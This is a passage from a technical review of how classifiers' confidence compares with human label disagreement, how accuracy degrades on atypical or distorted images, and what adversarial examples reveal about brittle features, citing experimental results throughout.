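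Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found the same reversal with trained networks. A network trained on the vote shares in ChaosNLI matched human opinion much better than one trained on majority labels, but its standard ECE was worse (0.098 against 0.036).

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the classifier's probabilities with the human votes on each input separately. Their strictest measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities and the vote shares. Temperature scaling with majority labels reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. After scaling, the network made fewer very large errors, but it also matched the vote shares almost exactly on fewer inputs.

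Tao and colleagues reply that ECE remains useful if it is computed against randomly drawn human labels instead of the majority label. If 70% of people choose A, a random label is A 70% of the time, so the perfect model, with a confidence of 0.7, no longer looks miscalibrated. ECE then measures how closely confidence matches the chance that a randomly chosen person agrees with the classifier. They also report scores that compare the classifier's full distribution with the human one.

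This answers the objection about majority labels but not the one about averaging. Suppose everyone agrees on one image and 60% agree on another, and a classifier has a confidence of 0.8 on both. Over many such pairs, its ECE against random labels is zero, although its confidence is 20 points off on every image. Isotonic regression, one of the corrections that Tao and colleagues fitted to the vote shares, had the lowest ECE on the CIFAR-10H ResNet-50 (0.72%). But its Brier score, which is based on squared differences between probabilities, was worse than that of ordinary temperature scaling with majority labels (0.115 against 0.112).

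Checking a classifier's confidence on individual inputs takes many more votes per input than checking it on average. If opinion is truly split 70 to 30, the shares among five randomly chosen people differ from the true shares by 0.17 on average, so even a perfect prediction would look badly wrong. With a hundred people, the average difference is about 0.04. Few datasets have that many votes per input, which is a practical reason to keep the averaged measure even though it can miss errors on individual inputs.

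### Training on the votes themselves

Vote shares can also serve as training targets, called soft labels. The simplest method replaces the single label in the cross-entropy penalty with the shares. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026), networks trained on CIFAR-10H's soft labels had a calibration error of 0.019, compared with 0.070 for majority labels, and slightly higher accuracy (86.9% compared with 85.7%). Drawing one human vote per image at the start of each pass through the data worked equally well, because the average penalty is the same.

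Soft labels can teach a network which inputs are ambiguous. Kohli measured the correlation between the entropy of a network's probabilities and the entropy of human votes across ChaosNLI test items. It was 0.64 after training on soft labels and 0.49 after training on majority labels. Temperature scaling left it at 0.49. Label smoothing, which moves the same small amount of probability from every majority label to all categories, gave 0.45 to 0.49 at the five strengths he tried. About ten votes per item produced most of the improvement in how closely the network's probabilities matched the human votes, but learning which items people dispute took 20 to 50 votes.

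A study with fewer votes per item found almost no such learning. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) used 9,553 Instagram comments that five people had rated as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. The team started with a network trained on majority labels and calculated how much of the possible improvement in its Brier score each method achieved. Temperature scaling achieved 50%, a 12-parameter correction fitted to the vote shares achieved 67%, and training on the shares as well raised this to 70%.

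However, the network was only slightly less certain about contested comments than about clear ones. When a contested comment was paired with a clear one, the network's entropy was higher for the contested comment only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Calibration didn't change this. The small number of votes may be part of the reason. When opinion is split 70 to 30, five people will still all agree 17% of the time, so some comments that look clear are really contested. The text of a comment may also give few clues about whether people will disagree on its severity.

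### Soft labels or simply better labels?

Collecting several votes per image can also correct wrong labels, so an apparent gain from soft labels may come from the corrections. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They recruited 480 people to annotate about 3,000 MNIST images and 2,500 from Ambiguous-MNIST, a synthetic set made by blending two digits inside an image generator. For each image, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. Each image received about six annotations.

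The majority's choice differed from the original label for about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the synthetic ones, whose original labels came from another network's probabilities. The team deliberately included many images that were hard for a network to learn, so neither figure estimates the error rate of the full dataset.

They trained networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on soft labels, and tested all of them against the new majority labels. The table shows the results for LeNet, a small convolutional network. The last two columns give the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_k π_k log(π_k / p_k), which is zero when the network's probabilities p_k equal the human shares π_k and grows as the two become more different.

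| Test images | Accuracy gain from corrected labels | Further gain from soft labels | Divergence with corrected labels | Divergence with soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unanimous | −0.4 points | +1.6 points | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| MNIST, disputed | −0.2 | +2.9 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, unanimous | +14.8 | +4.0 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, disputed | +4.4 | +4.4 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

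On the synthetic images that people found clear, most of the gain in accuracy came from correcting the labels. Soft labels mainly helped on the disputed images, where they cut the divergence by about half or more, and for LeNet they did not worsen results on the unanimous ones. The accuracy gains are less certain because the unanimous part of the synthetic test set has only about 75 images, so a 4-point gain is three images. The figures are, however, averages over six training runs.

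The synthetic labels were easy for a network to learn even though people disagreed with them. LeNet trained on those labels scored 88% on the disputed images when tested against the same labels, and 56% when tested against the human majority's labels. A classifier can therefore score well on generated images near the edges of a category when it has only learned another network's boundary.

### Giving several answers: the dermatology case

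One way to act on a classifier's doubt is conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible categories. In a simple version with 90% coverage, a researcher takes 999 held-out examples, records the classifier's probability for the correct label of each, and finds the 100th smallest. For a new input, the set includes every category whose probability is at least that high. The sets contain the correct label at least 90% of the time, provided that the new inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones. This holds even for a poor classifier, but its sets will be larger.

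The guarantee refers to whatever labels the researcher used. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, examined what this means for diagnosing skin disease, using 1,949 cases and 419 possible conditions. For each case, dermatologists had listed the conditions they considered plausible, starting with the most likely. The team gave each doctor's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and so on, then added up the weights for each condition and rescaled the totals to sum to 1. If one doctor lists eczema and then psoriasis, and another lists only psoriasis, eczema gets 0.4 and psoriasis 0.6.

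The prediction sets were meant to contain the label 73% of the time, in line with the classifier's accuracy when it is allowed three guesses. When the only label was the top-weighted condition, the sets met this target but contained just 62% of the dermatologists' total weight on average. One set left out melanoma, a dangerous cancer, although experts had listed it.

To correct this, Stutz and colleagues drew ten labels for each held-out case in proportion to the weights and used all of them to set the threshold. The sets then covered 73% of the weight on average, but their average size grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions. Because the ten labels for a case share one image, the proof guarantees only that the chance of a miss is at most twice the 27% allowed. Using one label per case restores the full guarantee, but the results vary more from draw to draw.

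Like temperature scaling, this method adjusts a single number. Lowering the threshold generally enlarges the sets, but the classifier's probabilities still determine which patients get large ones. Coverage is also averaged over patients, so full coverage of easy cases can offset omissions in disputed ones. The weights represent dermatologists' opinions, which may all be wrong about a patient's disease.

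### Leaving the decision to a person

Another way to handle doubt is abstention, where the classifier answers only when its confidence is high enough and a person decides the rest. With a fixed threshold, this depends directly on calibration. If the threshold is 0.85, a classifier with 0.95 confidence in a label will answer even if only 70% of experts would choose that label.

Many organisations have a fixed amount of staff time and have people review the inputs with the lowest confidence. With two categories, temperature scaling never changes the order of the confidences, so it doesn't change which inputs people review.

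Bisharat and colleagues tested whether knowing how much people actually disagreed would improve the choice of which comments to remove. When they removed the 30% of comments with the lowest confidence, the network's accuracy on the rest was 77.0%. A ranking that combined confidence with the entropy of the human votes gave 77.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. When they removed half the comments, the combined ranking gave 82.8%, against 79.7% for confidence alone. But part of that gain comes from an easier test, because accuracy here means agreement with the majority label, and removing the most disputed comments also removes the least reliable labels.

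## Do errors rise gradually as inputs become less typical?

On average, classifiers make steadily more errors as inputs become rarer or more distorted. But a smooth average can hide abrupt failures, which are common in the few experiments that follow single inputs. The relevant inputs are those that people classify without doubt, such as a penguin, a chair seen from below or a slightly blurred dog.

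### Ways to measure atypicality

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, define the atypicality of an input x as

a(x) = −max_y log P(x|y)

where P(x|y) is the density of x among members of category y. An input is atypical if it is rare in every category. Nobody knows these densities for photographs, so the team estimated them in the network's last hidden layer by fitting a normal distribution to each category's features. Distance to the nearest training examples is an alternative.

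In the example of objects A and B, with the original variance of 1, a(x) is 0.92 at x = 1, 1.42 at x = 0 and 2.92 at x = 3. The object at x = 3 is the most atypical of the three and also the easiest to classify, since it is almost certainly a B. But the borderline object at x = 0 is more atypical than the one at x = 1, so some borderline inputs also score as atypical. The measure also depends on the network's own features, so a photograph of a penguin counts as typical if the network places it among photographs of seals.

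Human typicality ratings avoid that problem, but they usually cover words such as "robin" and "penguin" rather than individual photographs. Language models are a doubtful substitute for human raters. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) reports that earlier studies found only a moderate correlation between the models' typicality judgements and people's.

A different approach is to ask how well networks do on an example they haven't seen. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, define

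C_n(x, y) = E_D [ P( f(x; D∖{(x, y)}) = y ) ]

Here D is a random training set of n examples, and f(x; D∖{(x, y)}) is the answer given by a network trained on D without the example (x, y). Averaging over different values of n gives the consistency score. For CIFAR-10, the team trained 2,000 networks at each of nine training-set sizes and tested each network on the images left out of its training set.

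The lowest-scoring images included mislabelled images, ambiguous images and unusual forms such as a burning forest or a fallen bottle. Networks did badly on them, sometimes worse than chance, even after training on 90% of the data. Jiang and colleagues compare this to children who start saying "goed" as they hear more English, because they apply the regular pattern to an exception.

Some measures take less compute because they need only one network. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) records the probability that a network gives to an example's label after each pass through the training data. The paper calls the mean of these probabilities confidence, and it is high for easy examples. It calls their standard deviation variability, which is high if the probability changes a lot during training.

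*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) defines prediction depth as the layer from which a network's answer is effectively settled. To find it, one guesses the answer at each layer from the training examples with the most similar features. The prediction depth is the layer from which these guesses always match the network's final output. For easy examples, this happens within a few layers.

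The consistency score and these less compute-intensive measures capture difficulty, and atypicality is only one cause of difficulty. A clear photograph with the wrong label can get the same score as a rare kind of chair, so someone has to look at the images to tell them apart.

### Accuracy on rare and oddly posed objects

Yuksekgonul and colleagues grouped test inputs by atypicality. From the most typical group to the least, accuracy fell and calibration error rose steadily, both for image classifiers and for a language model that classified texts. Among inputs on which a network had similar confidence, it was more overconfident on the atypical ones. This comparison partly separates atypical inputs from borderline ones, on which confidence should be lower anyway.

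They also proved that overconfidence grows with atypicality in a simple linear classifier that learns many weights from limited data. Intuitively, this happens because errors in the weights shift the logits further when an input's measurements are large. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and a weak relation between inputs and labels, so it supports the experiments but doesn't explain deep networks.

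In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) tested 25 vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, on 100 medical images of rare anatomy and 100 matched images of ordinary anatomy. The questions were simple, such as how many fingers a hand has. Average accuracy was 71% on ordinary anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy. GPT-5, the best model on the rare images, fell from 79.9% to 43.9%, while three medical students fell only from 91.2% to 83.0%.

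When the models made mistakes, they usually gave the textbook answer. For hands with more than five fingers, they answered "five" 74% of the time. A model that ignored the image and always gave the textbook answer would score 100% on ordinary anatomy and 0% on rare anatomy, so the high scores on ordinary images probably overstate how well the models interpret images. When Mayer and colleagues let leading models answer "unsure", they did so for 2.5% of the rare images and 3.1% of the ordinary ones, so they were no more likely to express uncertainty about rare cases. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

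Unusual poses are a milder test, because the object itself is ordinary. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rotated 3D models of 51 objects and had people and networks choose between two labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. People with unlimited time were right on 98.9% of rotated objects. The best of five networks trained only for vision was right on 70.1%, although these networks were almost perfect on upright objects.

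Nearly half of the rotated images were ones that another network had misclassified, which makes the networks look worse. On the other half, the best vision network scored 82%, while people still scored close to 100%. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, scored 97.7% on all the rotated images, so by 2024 models did not always have a large gap on odd poses. People were also much less accurate when they saw each image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds.

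### Why rare subtypes may have to be memorised

A network has memorised a training label if it gives that label after training on the example but probably wouldn't have if that example had been left out. Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that memorising may be necessary for near-optimal accuracy when the data contain many rare subtypes.

Suppose a tenth of all images belong to 1,000 rare subtypes, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. In a training set of 10,000 images, each subtype has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once and a 37% chance of not appearing at all. The roughly 370 subtypes that appear once make up 3.7% of new images. A network that memorises those single examples can label these new images correctly. If it treats the examples as noise, and nothing else in the data reveals their labels, it gets that 3.7% wrong, in addition to its errors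 on subtypes it never saw.

But a single example might also be a labelling mistake. *SoK* (2023) notes that networks memorise useless and mislabelled examples along with useful ones, and that how strongly they memorise an example does not show whether it is useful. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising can hurt accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. But memorised examples may also help beyond their own subtype. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that networks can combine what they memorised from several rare examples.

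Feldman's argument also suggests why accuracy can fall smoothly with rarity. The probability that a subtype with frequency p appears at least once among n training examples is about 1 − e^(−np), which is 95% if np = 3, 63% if np = 1 and 10% if np = 0.1. If a network recognises exactly the subtypes that appeared in its training data, its average accuracy declines gradually as subtypes become rarer, even though it either recognises a particular subtype or doesn't.

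### Accuracy as images get worse

Hendrycks and Dietterich made graded distortion a standard test in 2019 with ImageNet-C. It has 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five severity levels, with 50,000 images for each combination (*Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*, 2026). Fixed settings in a program determine the levels. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) contrasts them with the levels in image-quality tests, where equal steps are supposed to look equally large to people. The shape of an accuracy curve therefore depends partly on how the designers spaced the levels.

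Accuracy often barely changes at first. For CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, *SwordBench* (2026) found a visible drop only from severity 3 under one kind of noise and from severity 4 under another. It left out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object, so people can no longer classify the image without doubt.

*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested nine vision-language models with 42 kinds of alteration at three strengths. On one set of questions, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points in 2 of the 378 combinations of model and alteration at low strength, 9 at medium and 38 at high. Turning images upside down or inverting their colours also caused drops of this size in some models. Neither change removes any detail, so unfamiliarity alone can make an image difficult.

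Models become less certain as images get worse, but not by enough. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) used APS prediction sets, which are meant to contain the correct category 90% of the time. As severity rose from 1 to 5, average coverage fell from 90.5% to 86.6% for CLIP and from 88.5% to 70.0% for SigLIP, a similar model. Coverage fell even though the sets grew much larger, containing 146 to 271 categories under the strongest noise.

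Models' own predictions don't reliably show how much their accuracy will fall. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), 27 open models predicted how much less accurately they would count objects as images became more crowded. All 27 predicted too small a drop, and 22 predicted almost the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash counted large numbers of objects far more accurately than the other models.

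### People and networks on the same distorted images

Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2018 that people were much better than networks at recognizing distorted images. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, measured this advantage for noise. They mixed images with noise in different proportions and found the share of image at which accuracy reached 50%. With independent noise in each pixel, people needed a share of 0.255, while eight standard networks needed 0.535 on average. Most of the networks' accuracy collapsed as the share fell from 0.6 to 0.4. After training on noisy images, however, one network did better than all 20 people.

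The newest large comparison has a different result. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C is no longer a test of unfamiliar images, because networks trained on web pictures have already seen plenty of blur and noise. They designed six stranger distortions and gave them to 58 models and 19 people, who sorted the images into 16 categories. Here are the accuracies of one large vision transformer on four of the distortions:

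| Distortion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other pictures | 89.0% | 71.9% | 35.8% | 14.3% | 14.7% |
| Vertical lines | 79.9% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 36.1% | 19.4% |
| Glitches | 95.9% | 86.2% | 63.6% | 55.6% | 47.1% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 99.7% | 98.4% | 95.1% | 90.7% | 56.6% |

Li and colleagues chose the distortion levels to produce a gradual decline in accuracy, so the decline itself isn't a finding. When they trained the same network further on distorted images, its accuracy on images with the strongest vertical lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Most of its earlier errors on those images therefore came from unfamiliarity rather than from information missing from the images.

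Across all six distortions, the best network scored 67.5% and the best person 55.2%. People did slightly better on mosaics (58.0% against 53.6%), but the best network did much better on images covered with geometric shapes (81.0% against 40.4%). Li and colleagues suspect that networks use the bits of background visible between the shapes. People and networks also tended to fail on different images, so a network that matches people's accuracy may still misclassify images that people get right.

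### How abrupt failures produce a smooth average

Two hypothetical classifiers each sort 100 images into two categories at five severities. The abrupt classifier gives an image's correct category a probability of 0.99 until the image fails and 0.01 from then on. Ten images first fail at severity 1, twenty at 2, forty at 3, twenty at 4 and ten at 5. At each severity, the gradual classifier gives every image's correct category the same probability, which is the abrupt classifier's average at that severity.

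| Severity | Average probability of the correct category (both) | Accuracy, abrupt classifier | Accuracy, gradual classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 70% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.11 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0% | 0% |

The two classifiers have nearly the same average probabilities, and their accuracies are misleading. Accuracy falls gradually for the classifier that fails abruptly on every image, because the images fail at different severities, but it drops all at once for the classifier whose probabilities fall gradually. The difference is visible in the probabilities for individual images. At severity 2, the abrupt classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 70 images and 0.01 on the other 30, while the gradual classifier gives it 0.70 on all 100.

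An error rate under random noise is also an average, because each noisy copy of an image is a separate input with its own answer. For the image that lay 0.23 from a flat boundary, 1% of noisy copies fall on the wrong side at σ = 0.1, 12% at σ = 0.2 and 28% at σ = 0.4. The error rate for this one image therefore rises smoothly, however steeply confidence changes at the boundary.

### What happens to single inputs

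People's thresholds also differ from image to image. Jang and colleagues let 800 images emerge slowly from noise and recorded when people recognised each one. When they split the people into two groups at random, the groups' thresholds for the images correlated at 0.94. A standard network's thresholds correlated with people's at only 0.24, and the noise-trained network's at 0.53.

Human recognition of a single image can fail suddenly. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes an experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer name the object. Between the smallest recognisable version and the next one down, the share of people who could name the object fell by 0.71 on average. For computer models, the drop on the same images was only 0.14. But the researchers had picked these images because they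 were at the threshold of human recognition, and the models' thresholds may have been at different levels of cropping or blurring.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on 849 questions, using 19 types of image corruption at five severities. Of the answers that were right on the clean image, 23% were wrong on the corrupted one. This overstates the usual rate, because the team selected questions on which corruption changed the answers of smaller models. Some answers went wrong at one severity and were right again at a higher one, so it is a simplification to give each image a single severity threshold for errors.

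Confidence was also a poor warning of errors in their results. When the answer stayed right, confidence fell by only 0.02 on average. When it went from right to wrong, the confidences on the clean and corrupted images added up to 1.68 on average. Since confidence can't exceed 1, the wrong answers had an average confidence of at least 0.68. These averages could miss a dip in confidence near the point where the answer changed.

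A study with finer steps gives some evidence of such a dip. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) gave MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, images with noise or blur at 14 increasing levels, with a completely black image at the last level. They used only images that the model had initially classified correctly with confidence above roughly 0.91. At the blur level where performance on skin images first became no better than always giving the same answer, 65% of answers were wrong, but only about a quarter of those wrong answers had very high confidence. At stronger levels, 79% of wrong answers did.

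This is consistent with confidence falling near the boundary and rising again on the wrong side, although the figures describe groups of images, not how confidence changed for each image. The model's answers were also fragile before any distortion. When Hao and Floresca reversed the order of the possible diagnoses, the model was still confidently correct on only 40% of the undistorted skin images.

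A correct answer may have nothing to do with the picture. When completely black images replaced 346 skin images, MedGemma diagnosed actinic keratosis every time, so it was correct in the 64 cases that really were actinic keratosis. On yes-or-no questions about radiology images, 37 of 128 answers stayed correct at every level of noise and with the black image, and the correct answer was "no" in 34 of those cases.

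## What does the direction to the nearest boundary reveal about brittle features?

The smallest change to an image that alters an ordinary classifier's answer is usually a pattern that looks like noise to people. Part of this pattern is correlated with the new category in photographs, and part is specific to one network's weights. Adversarial training makes the pattern much easier for people to recognise, but it can also leave a network insensitive to changes that should alter its answer.

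### Reading the gradient

Write g for the gap f_i − f_j between the logits of the category a network has chosen and a rival category. The input gradient ∇g lists how fast g changes with each pixel value. A small step against ∇g closes the gap faster than an equally long step in any other direction. If an experimenter instead moves the image along a chosen path, such as from a duck to a rabbit, the gap changes at the rate

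slope = ∇g · u = ‖∇g‖ cos θ

where u is a vector of length 1 along the path and θ is the angle between the path and the gradient. The slope along a path can therefore be gentle even where the boundary is very close in another direction. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, illustrate this with a flat slice through the space around an image along two random directions, in which the boundary is far away.

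The example of objects A and B shows how a gradient can point along a faint pattern. A second, independent reading of each object cut the best possible error rate from 16% to about 8%. Suppose the instrument records that reading on a scale twenty times smaller, so that it centres on −0.05 for A and +0.05 for B, with a standard deviation of 0.05. It is exactly as informative as before, and the best classifier's gap between B and A is

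g = 2x₁ + 40x₂

A typical B, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.05, has a gap of 4, half of it from each reading. But the gradient, (2, 40), points almost entirely along x₂. Lowering x₂ by 0.1 closes the gap, while x₁ alone would have to fall by 2. Along the straight path from a typical A to a typical B, the gap's slope is only 4, a tenth of the gradient's length. The second reading is a brittle feature even though the classifier makes as few errors as possible.

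The example also shows that a gradient doesn't measure how much a feature contributes to an answer. Both readings add 2 to the gap, but the gradient is twenty times larger for one of them.

Saturation can remove a feature from the gradient. With two categories, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p)∇g, where g is the difference between the two logits. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the boundary but only 0.000045 when g is 10, so researchers should take the gradient of the logits, not of the confidence. Units inside the network can also saturate. If either ears or a tail is enough to bring a network's "dog" logit to its maximum, the gradient may be zero for both features in a picture that shows both. A ReLU unit with a negative input also passes on no gradient. To avoid such problems, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) adds a little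 noise to each input before computing an attack.

Gradients are noisy as well. In a ReLU network, the gradient can change abruptly at the borders between flat-sided regions of the input space, so two nearly identical images can have quite different gradients. Averaging the gradient over slightly altered copies of an image gives a more stable result, but it describes the neighbourhood around the image instead of the image itself.

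### Training on labels that look wrong

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) tests whether the noise-like patterns are useful information, like the second reading, or just flaws in a network. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, and writes the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input. In the example, an attacker who can move each object by 0.1 lowers the average for x₁ from 1 to 0.9, but lowers the average for x₂ from 0.05 to −0.05, so the second reading then points to the wrong category.

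For the test, they trained an ordinary network and picked a new category for each of its training images. They used the network to alter each image slightly so that it would put the image in the new category, then gave the image that label. To a person, the resulting set looks mislabelled. They then trained a fresh network on only this set and measured its accuracy on normal, correctly labelled test photographs.

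They chose the new categories either at random or by a fixed rule, which might label every dog a "frog". Their second dataset, Restricted ImageNet, groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad animal categories.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
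| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule's 43.7% is the lower of the two results, but it is stronger evidence that networks can learn from the faint patterns. Under that rule, a picture's visible content predicts the wrong label throughout training, so a network that relied on it would label dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The 43.7% must therefore come from the faint patterns. With random labels, the alterations might also add visible traces of the new category, although Ilyas and colleagues cite a reply by Gabriel Goh that found these contribute only a little accuracy. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

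*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, one of several replies published in the journal *Distill* in 2019, raises the possibility that the fresh network merely copies the old one, since every new label is the old network's answer. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the test also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the fresh network could only be copying features, as they had proposed, and not weights. They had also trained five architectures on images altered using a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

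### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no such information. He altered each image to reduce the sum

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y)

where L is the cross-entropy penalty. The first term pushes the attacked network f towards a new category t, and the second keeps ten other networks f_i at the original category y. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, these alterations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Standard alterations of the same size fooled a new network 52.1% of the time.

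He then repeated the fixed-rule test. A network trained on his special images scored 2.5% on normal CIFAR-10 images and 75.9% when he shifted the test labels by the same rule, so it had learned only the visible content. For standard alterations the two figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so visible content had more influence than the faint patterns there too. Ilyas and colleagues had found in their own experiments that the faint patterns had more influence. They replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that examples that neither fool nor teach other networks fit their account.

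How common is each type? Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starts. If an alteration changes the attacked network's answer but hardly affects the copies, it probably exploits a quirk of that network. The table gives the share of successful alterations that moved the copies' average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two categories:

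| Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

For an ordinary network, the nearest boundary is often a quirk, and brittle features become more common than quirks a few brightness levels farther out. Quirks made up a higher share of successful alterations with adversarial training, but far fewer alterations succeeded, so this doesn't mean that the training creates more quirks. At 5/255, the adversarially trained network still classified 78.8% of images correctly, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary one. All the copies share one architecture and training procedure, so the method counts any flaw that such networks reliably develop as a pattern in the data.

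Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, give a reason to take that possibility seriously. They made images that contained only an ordinary classifier's brittle features and used them to train networks without labels, for example to fill in missing patches or remove noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy they got with normal images. In the worst case across four training methods, the ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.307 for brittle features and 0.791 for robust ones. Brittle features are therefore informative mainly to networks trained in the same way as the one they came from. That makes them less like the features in the second reading, which any method could use, but it doesn't undo the result on normal photographs.

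### Why adversarial training makes gradients look meaningful

A picture of an ordinary network's input gradient looks like speckle, while an adversarially trained network's gradient tends to show outlines and parts of objects. Ilyas and colleagues derive a version of this effect for two categories with normal distributions, centred on μ and −μ and with the same covariance matrix Σ. Ordinary training learns both correctly. Adversarial training still learns the right centres but replaces the covariance with

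Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ is larger for stronger attacks. The classifier behaves as if every feature were more variable than it is, and the change is greatest, in proportion, for features that vary little.

For the two readings, setting 1/λ to 0.1 raises the assumed variance of x₁ from 1 to 1.19 and of x₂ from 0.0025 to 0.117. The gap becomes 1.68x₁ + 0.85x₂. The angle between the gradient and the line joining the two centres shrinks from 84° to 24°, so the gradient now points roughly from a typical A to a typical B. A typical B's distance from the boundary grows from 0.10 to 0.91, but the error rate rises from 8% to 15% because the classifier now barely uses the second reading.

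This explains why the gradient turns away from faint patterns, but not why the remaining directions should make sense to people, since the average pixel-by-pixel difference between dogs and cats is a blur.

In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis examine superposition as a possible cause of brittleness. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles, and activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can therefore change a target feature by nudging many unrelated ones, which would look like noise. Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Results in ResNet-18 image classifiers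 were consistent with this, though superposition could only be measured indirectly there. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The classifier with two readings supports the second half of that conclusion, since it is brittle even though its features are at right angles.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the small experiment with 30 strong features, scaled by 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, including two at which ordinary training dropped none. But the design almost guarantees this result, because the attack was strong enough to erase or overwhelm any weak feature. Its length was roughly 1, a tenth of the average input's, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2.

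The best evidence that people share these directions comes from *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023). Gaziv and colleagues altered photographs by following the gradients of several ResNet-50 networks, then showed people each altered photograph for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine animals they saw. The alterations had a Euclidean length of up to 30, or about 20 brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly. Random noise of that length doesn't affect people's answers, and alterations from an ordinary network hardly affected them. But alterations from a network trained against attacks of length 3 changed about 90% of people's answers. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

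The agreement is incomplete, because people typically needed alterations about twice as large as a similarly trained network did for the same effect. People also had to choose from nine animals, so they could have answered "cat" for a strange dog with some cat-like parts. Adversarial training may not be the only way to produce such gradients. *Persistent Classification* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2024) notes that networks smoothed with random noise have them too. It also found that training a network to keep its gradients within the directions in which real data vary made the network more robust, so gradients can influence robustness as well as be influenced by it.

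### Changes that people see and a network ignores

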